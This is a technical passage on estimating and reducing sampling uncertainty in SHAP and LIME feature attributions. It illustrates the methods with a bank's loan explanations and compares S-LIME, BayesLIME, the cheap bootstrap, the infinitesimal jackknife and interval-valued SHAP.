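Explanations of 10,000 predictions with 20 features contain 200,000 attributions. If the bank tests each one against zero at the 5% level, and none of the features has any effect, it should expect 10,000 false positives, an average of one per customer.

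In practice some features do matter. Suppose 150,000 of the true attributions are zero and the test detects 80% of the other 50,000. The bank then reports 40,000 real effects and 7,500 false ones, so about 16% of its findings are wrong. If each customer's letter mentions only the significant features, thousands of customers may be given a reason that played no part in their case.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. An attribution would then have to be at least about 5.2 standard errors from zero, and the bank would miss many real effects. Bootstrap percentiles can't be estimated that far into the tails without millions of replicates, so the bank would have to rely on the standard error and a normal approximation. A milder remedy controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong findings among those the bank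 reports.

The bank can also draw a fresh perturbation sample for each customer and keep only the effects that are significant both times with the same sign. Medical researchers can rarely repeat a test so easily. About 190 of the 7,500 false positives would remain, along with roughly 32,000 of the real effects, and the second round would take another 14 hours of model calls. The two rounds have to use separate samples, because a resample from the cache would largely repeat the chance results that produced the false positives.

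Statistical significance is a poor way to define instability for the same reason. A check that wrongly flags 5% of stable explanations will raise about 15 false alarms in a random sample of 300, even if all 300 are stable. A limit on the size of the error, such as the standard error of 0.02, avoids this as long as the bank uses enough replicates to distinguish explanations just below the limit from those just above it.

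## Cheaper ways to estimate the same uncertainty

The bank can apply a limit such as 0.02 to any sound estimate of the standard error, whether or not it comes from a bootstrap. Several methods can estimate it with few or no replicates. They save little computation for the explainer's own sampling error, because resampling cached results already needs no new model calls. They are more useful when each replicate requires new calls or a new model.

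### A formula for KernelSHAP

Watson doubted that easy formulas for these standard errors exist, but Covert and Lee had already derived one for their unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. Write each coalition as a row $z$ with a one for every feature it contains. Ordinary KernelSHAP estimates two things from the sampled coalitions: the matrix $A$, which is the average of $zz^\top$, and the vector $b$, which is the average of $z\,(v(z)-v(\emptyset))$. Since $A$ doesn't depend on the model, the variant calculates it exactly and estimates only $b$. The covariance of the attributions after $n$ coalitions is then

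$$\frac1n\,C\,\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(Z\,v(Z)\bigr)\,C^\top,\qquad C=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}}{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

The matrix $C$ converts errors in $b$ into errors in the attributions and keeps the attributions' sum fixed. The software can update the uncertainty estimate as it samples coalitions, without bootstrap replicates.

In the loan case, the formula gives each attribution a standard error of $0.45/\sqrt n$. With three coalitions, the standard error is 0.26, nine times the 0.029 of ordinary KernelSHAP. When income is drawn twice and debt once, as in the earlier example, the unbiased variant gives 0.30 for income and 0.10 for debt, which reverses the true order. Ordinary KernelSHAP does better because the uneven draw affects both $A$ and $b$, and the two errors largely cancel.

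The loan case isn't unusual. On four datasets, the run-time comparison by Covert and Lee implies that the unbiased variant needs about 24, 30, 36 and 1,269 times as many coalitions as ordinary KernelSHAP for the same accuracy. They recommend the ordinary version, for which they have no formula. Instead, they suggest computing separate estimates from small batches of $m$ coalitions and scaling down their covariance:

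$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac mn\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_m).$$

Estimating the uncertainty from 2,000 coalitions in ten batches of 200 takes ten extra regressions instead of the 1,000 that a typical bootstrap needs. But ten values give only a rough standard deviation. The scaling also assumes that the variance is proportional to $1/n$, which held in the researchers' experiments but which they couldn't prove.

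Mayer and Wüthrich have since provided a formula for sampled KernelSHAP that closely matched the spread over 1,000 runs. Watson's doubt therefore no longer applies to the error from sampling coalitions. He may still be right about the Python package's default settings, which keep only the top ten features, since Covert and Lee's formula doesn't cover feature selection.

The variance also lets the bank predict the cost of an explanation before paying for it. The stopping rule that *shapr* uses ends the sampling when the largest standard deviation falls below a fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If $s_1$ is the largest standard deviation for a single coalition, so that $n$ coalitions reduce it to $s_1/\sqrt n$, the number of coalitions required is about

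$$\hat N=\frac1{t^2}\left(\frac{s_1}{\max_j\hat\phi_j-\min_j\hat\phi_j}\right)^2 .$$

For the loan, with $t=0.01$, the rule requires 2,500 coalitions for ordinary KernelSHAP and 202,500 for the unbiased variant, if the explainer keeps drawing them at random. Ordinary KernelSHAP would need only seven coalitions to meet the bank's own limit of 0.02. The rule requires many more coalitions when attributions are close together, because a gap a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many. In tests, the forecasts were too high at first and improved as sampling continued.

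### Sampling until the next feature is clear

A standard error doesn't show whether another run would select the same features. Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to test this for the older version of LIME, in which the lasso adds features one by one:

1. Draw $n$ copies, run the model on them and start with no features selected.
2. For each remaining feature, average the product of its value and the current residual over the copies. Call the two largest averages $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, after changing signs so that both are positive.
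3. Accept the leading feature if
$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\tau^2}{n}},$$
where $\hat\tau^2$ is the variance over the copies of the difference between the two products and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for $\alpha=5\%$.
4. If the leading feature fails the test with a p-value of $p$, increase the sample to $n'=n\,(z_\alpha/z_p)^2$ copies and start again.
5. Stop when enough features have passed. If $n'$ exceeds a chosen maximum, run the selection once at that maximum without testing.

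The formula has a 2 under the root because a second run would have its own sampling error. If the test fails with $p=0.20$ at 1,000 copies, S-LIME requires about 3,800. With $p=0.45$, it requires 171,000. If the two features were exactly tied, it would never finish without a maximum number of copies.

Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on each case and measured the average Jaccard overlap of the top features. One model was a random forest for breast cancer. The other was a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 hours, which gives LIME 600 features. The sepsis columns show the first of two patients:

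| Features compared | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME used 1,000 copies in every run, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer model and 100,000 for the sepsis model. Much of the improvement may come from the larger samples. The test itself contributes by choosing the sample size for each case, and measuring that contribution would require comparing S-LIME with plain LIME at the same average number of copies. At the maximum sample size, an S-LIME explanation for sepsis needs as many model calls as 100 ordinary LIME runs, but it uses them all to produce a single, more accurate explanation.

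S-LIME's test compares only the top two candidates at each step. If five steps are independent and each barely passes at the 5% level, a new run has only about a 77% chance of making all five choices again. S-LIME also gives no interval for the coefficients. Zhou and colleagues say similar tests would work for other methods that add features one at a time, as LIME's current software does when the limit is six features or fewer.

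The same reasoning applies to SHAP rankings, because the standard error of the difference between two attributions can be computed from their covariance. In the loan case, this standard error is $0.10/\sqrt n$ for ordinary KernelSHAP. By S-LIME's criterion, about six coalitions would be enough to settle the order of debt and income, although the normal approximation is rough for so few. If the bank's letter only ranks the reasons, the bank can stop sampling long before the 2,500 coalitions that the stopping rule requires.

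### A posterior for the coefficients

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replace replicates with a Bayesian regression. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the mismatch between the surrogate and the model as random noise:

$$f(x_i)=\phi^\top z_i+\epsilon_i,\qquad \epsilon_i\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_i}\right).$$

Copies with a small kernel weight $\pi_i$ are allowed larger errors. With standard priors, the posterior distribution of the coefficients for a given $\sigma^2$ is

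$$\phi\sim N\bigl(\hat\phi,\ \sigma^2V\bigr),\qquad V=\bigl(Z^\top WZ+I\bigr)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^\top Wy,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the copies, $W$ holds the kernel weights and $y$ the model's outputs. The identity matrix $I$ acts as LIME's ridge penalty, so $\hat\phi$ is exactly what LIME would report. The data determine $\sigma^2$ through the average weighted squared residual $s^2$. An approximate 95% interval for coefficient $j$ is therefore $\hat\phi_j\pm1.96\sqrt{s^2V_{jj}}$, at the cost of a single fit.

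For a curved model, this interval has the same flaw as the classical one. With 1,000 copies of the cubic $x^3-x$ between −1 and 1, it gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.0083 instead of 0.0103.

Uneven kernel weights can distort the interval more, as they do in the coefficients stability index. In the earlier example, where only a tenth of the copies had much weight, the regression would assume that the distant copies have enormous errors. Their actual errors would be ordinary in size, so the estimate of $\sigma^2$ would be small. The interval would again be about 3.2 times too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval would have a coverage rate of 46%. A row bootstrap avoids both problems.

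More copies narrow the posterior around the best-fitting line, even if that line describes the model badly. Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in the coefficients shrinks to zero, while the mismatch between the line and the model remains in the error term. For the cubic, the interval narrows around −0.4, although the slope at the explained input is −1, and the error term's standard deviation stays at 0.15. This may partly explain why BayesLIME's intervals covered the true gradient poorly in Ahn and colleagues' simulation.

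BayesLIME reports the error term separately, as the probability density of a zero error. This is a useful warning, but its value depends on the units of the model's output. It is about 2.6 for the cubic and would be about 0.026 if the output were in per cent.

In the main test of the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed explanations from 100 perturbations and checked whether the 95% intervals contained the values computed from 10,000 perturbations. Over 13 sets of cases from tabular and image data, the coverage rate was 91.4–97.2% for BayesLIME and 87.9–98.4% for BayesSHAP. This is good evidence that the intervals capture sampling error at ordinary kernel widths, where the weights differ little. The test cannot detect misspecification, because the reference values come from the same type of linear surrogate.

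The posterior also gives an estimate of how many more perturbations an explanation needs. After $S$ initial perturbations with average weight $\bar\pi$, the number still to draw is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

for a 95% interval of size $W$. With $S=200$, $s^2=0.01$, $\bar\pi=0.5$ and $W=0.02$, the formula asks for about 570 more. The paper calls $W$ the width of the interval, but the derivation makes it the distance from the centre to one end. A bank that wants a total width of 0.02 therefore has to enter 0.01, which raises the answer to nearly 2,900. The formula also assumes that each feature is switched on in half of the copies. In LIME's tables a copy shares the applicant's bin only a quarter of the time, so the total has to be about a third higher.

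For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at the strictest. With that many perturbations, the intervals were close to the requested size. The variation in these estimates is a good reason not to use one default sample size for every case.

Another proposal, focused sampling, favours perturbations for which the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. For pictures of French bulldogs, it came within a set distance of the reference explanation after 300 model calls, compared with over 450 for random sampling. But if the surrogate is misspecified, changing where the explainer samples can change the best-fitting line. Sampling the cubic only at the two ends of the range, for example, would give a slope of zero instead of −0.4. Slack and colleagues found no sign of this bias for the bulldogs,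 where focused and random sampling gave almost identical explanations after about 1,000 calls.

Their study with 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science tested whether explanations with low uncertainty are more meaningful. For each of 15 images of digits, the team generated explanations with sample sizes from about three to 3,000. They kept the LIME explanation with the highest fidelity and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest density at zero error, then hid the parts of the image that each one marked as most important. Participants misread 25.7% of the digits when LIME's choices were hidden and 30.7% when BayesLIME's were, which suggests that the parts BayesLIME chose were more important.

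The reported p-value of 0.028, from a one-sided test, doesn't fit the reported standard error of 0.003 for each rate, which would give a difference of five percentage points a far smaller p-value. The study supports using the error term to choose between explanations. Because participants never saw an interval, it doesn't show whether people understand or benefit from intervals around attributions.

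### Fewer refits

When each replicate means training another model, the simplest way to save is to train fewer. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, shows that even one replicate can give a valid interval if the sample is large. For an attribution $\hat\phi$ and replicates $\hat\phi^*_1,\dots,\hat\phi^*_B$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat\phi\pm t_B\,S,\qquad S^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B\bigl(\hat\phi^*_b-\hat\phi\bigr)^2,$$

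where $t_B$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. Unlike the usual bootstrap standard error, $S$ measures distances from the original estimate and divides by $B$.

In large samples, the original estimate's error and each replicate's distance from the original estimate behave like independent draws from the same normal distribution. Dividing the error by $S$ cancels that distribution's unknown standard deviation, and the ratio follows a t-distribution. The multiplier is large when $B$ is small because a few replicates can easily land close together by luck.

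Lam tested the method by estimating a percentile of an exponential distribution from 100 observations, 1,000 times for each $B$:

| Replicates | Multiplier $t_B$ | Average half-width, in true standard errors | Coverage rate, cheap bootstrap | Coverage rate, percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 92% | not possible |
| 2 | 4.30 | 3.8 | 93% | 32% |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.5 | 92% | 69% |
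| 10 | 2.23 | 2.2 | 92% | 80% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 2.0 | 94% | 92% |

With unlimited replicates, the half-width would be 1.96 standard errors. Ten replicates make the interval only 11% wider than that on average. Using one replicate is mostly of theoretical interest. If a single refit changed the attribution of debt from 0.25 to 0.23, the interval would run from about 0.00 to 0.50, compared with 0.19 to 0.31 if five refits gave 0.23, 0.28, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.25.

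For a refit bootstrap, ten trainings could therefore replace 1,000. In the earlier estimate, the time spent on model calls would fall from 579 days to about six. The t multiplier widens the interval to allow for the noise in a standard deviation calculated from ten values. *RoSHAP* also works with ten refits but makes no such allowance. With cached resampling, each replicate takes almost no computation, so using fewer saves little time.

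The bank mainly loses the shape of the distribution. The interval is always symmetric, and it relies on the attribution being roughly normal. If half of all refits use salary payments instead of income, a single refit has an even chance of matching the original exactly, and the interval then has no width. Ten refits might give an interval for income from −0.09 to 0.39, even though its attribution is always either 0.15 or zero.

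The formula also doesn't suit fresh runs of the explainer on one model. Each fresh run has its own error, as large as the original's, so the two typically differ by $\sqrt2$ standard errors. The bank should average such runs and use an ordinary t-interval. Random training seeds cause a similar problem, because seed noise affects both the original model and the refits. Lam gives a modified method for estimates that mix the two kinds of noise.

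### No refits at all

If the attribution changes smoothly with the training data, calculus can replace retraining. Give each customer $i$ a weight $w_i$, at first equal to 1, and work out how fast the attribution would change if that weight changed slightly. The infinitesimal jackknife, an old relative of the bootstrap, estimates the variance as

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{\partial\hat\phi}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 .$$

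For the mean of the six predicted risks, each derivative is the difference between that customer's risk and 0.40, divided by six. The formula gives a standard error of 0.053, the same value as using all 46,656 resamples.

For a logistic regression, the bank can calculate an attribution's standard error from the coefficient's standard error, without refitting the model. If SHAP explains the log-odds of default, the attribution of income is its coefficient times the applicant's income minus the average background income. Suppose the coefficient is −0.8 per £10,000, with a standard error of 0.1, and the applicant earns £15,000 less than average. Her attribution is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.15.

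For a neural network, computing the derivatives requires a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter and assumes that training ended at a clear minimum. The method fails for trees because a small change in the weights either leaves a split where it is or moves it abruptly.

Zhu and colleagues, whose method is designed for trees, keep all the splits and change only the leaf outputs. Suppose a leaf contains 50 training customers, 30 of whom defaulted, so its output is 0.60. Adding two imaginary customers with unknown outcomes could move it anywhere from 30/52 to 32/52, or 0.577 to 0.615. With the splits fixed, every SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs:

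$$\phi_j=\sum_{\ell}a_{j\ell}\,w_\ell .$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the output of leaf $\ell$, and $a_{j\ell}$ depends only on the splits, the explained input and the background data. The user chooses how many imaginary customers to add. To find the lowest possible $\phi_j$, the algorithm places them one at a time in whichever leaf lowers $\phi_j$ most, and finds the highest in the same way. This gives the exact limits for a single tree. For a random forest the intervals may be too wide, because the algorithm can combine leaves that no real input could reach together.

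In one example, a tree predicts that a patient doesn't have diabetes, and two imaginary patients are enough to blur the ranking. Blood glucose has an attribution of magnitude 0.137, with an interval from 0.133 to 0.141, and body mass index has 0.130, with an interval from 0.122 to 0.135. The intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of age, whose interval ends at 0.073. (Overlap is a cautious test. Zhu and colleagues point out that comparing two features under the same leaf outputs would be more precise.)

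To check the method, they retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of every attribution. They then calculated, for each test case, the rank correlation between these ranges and the lengths of their intervals. The averages with two imaginary customers were:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 |
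| Ionosphere | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The forest results look strong, but attribution size may explain part of them, because important features tend to have longer intervals and larger ranges than features the model hardly uses. A fair test would check whether the intervals predict the ranges better than attribution size does. The weaker results for single trees make sense, since retraining often changes a tree's splits, and a forest averages over many such changes.

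Fixed splits also hide the most serious kind of instability. If the deployed tree splits on income and never on salary payments, salary payments get an interval from zero to zero, even if refitted trees would often use them. The method needs no model calls or retraining, so it is a quick way to find attributions that depend on small leaves, but the number of imaginary customers isn't a confidence level.

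### Networks that predict the explanation

Monteiro Paes and colleagues train their fast explainer, the network that predicts attributions in a single step, on rough Shapley estimates from 12 random feature orders. With 20 features, each training example takes 241 model calls. At a millisecond per call, a thousand examples would take four minutes. Once trained, the explainer needs no calls to the bank's model to produce a new explanation.

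To find poor predictions, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute the variance of each attribution across networks with different seeds, then average over the features. Alternatively, another network can learn to predict the squared distance between the fast explanation and a rough sampled one. This distance also includes the noise of the sampled explanation, so the network may flag cases where the fast explanation is accurate.

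The user decides what share of cases can keep the fast explanation, and the software sets the threshold on a separate set of data. For the rest, the final explanation is a weighted average,

$$\lambda\,\hat\phi_{\text{fast}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\phi_{\text{sampled}},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen separately for groups of cases with similar uncertainty. The weight comes from comparing both explanations with another sampled one on the separate data.

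Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the squared error against expensive reference explanations. Keeping only the half of cases that looked safest reduced the average error of the fast explanations on all four datasets:

| Dataset | All cases | Safest half |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic language | 0.032 | 0.007 |

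The weighted average also worked better than switching to the sampled explanation. On the news data, that explanation used 32 model calls for 58 features, too few to determine the regression. Switching to it increased the error, while the weighted average still reduced it.

These scores rank cases by likely error but don't provide an interval. Changing the seed also leaves the training examples the same. The bank could instead train each network on a bootstrap sample of the examples, which would show how far the fast explanation depends on the customers in the training data. Neither method shows the effect of changes in the bank's own model, because every network is trained to explain the same model.

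The table compares the methods for one prediction that originally took $n$ model calls. Only the cheap bootstrap retrains the bank's model:

| Method | Source of variation covered | Extra model calls | Extra trainings | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for unbiased KernelSHAP | Coalitions | None for the estimate, but far more for equal accuracy | None | Enough coalitions for a normal approximation |
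| KernelSHAP in batches | Coalitions | None | None | Variance proportional to $1/n$ |
| S-LIME | Perturbed copies, for the choice of features only | Up to the chosen maximum | None | Only the top two candidates compete at each step |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Perturbed copies or coalitions | None | None | Surrogate errors act as noise that grows as the kernel weight falls |
| Cheap bootstrap with refits | Training data | $nB$ | $B$, for example 10 | Attributions are roughly normal across refits |
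| Infinitesimal jackknife | Training data | None, but needs derivatives | None | Attributions change smoothly with the training data |
| Interval-valued SHAP | Leaf outputs | None | None | The splits stay the same |
| Selective Explanations | Error of the fast explainer | For flagged cases and the training examples | One or more small networks | Disagreement or predicted error identifies poor explanations |
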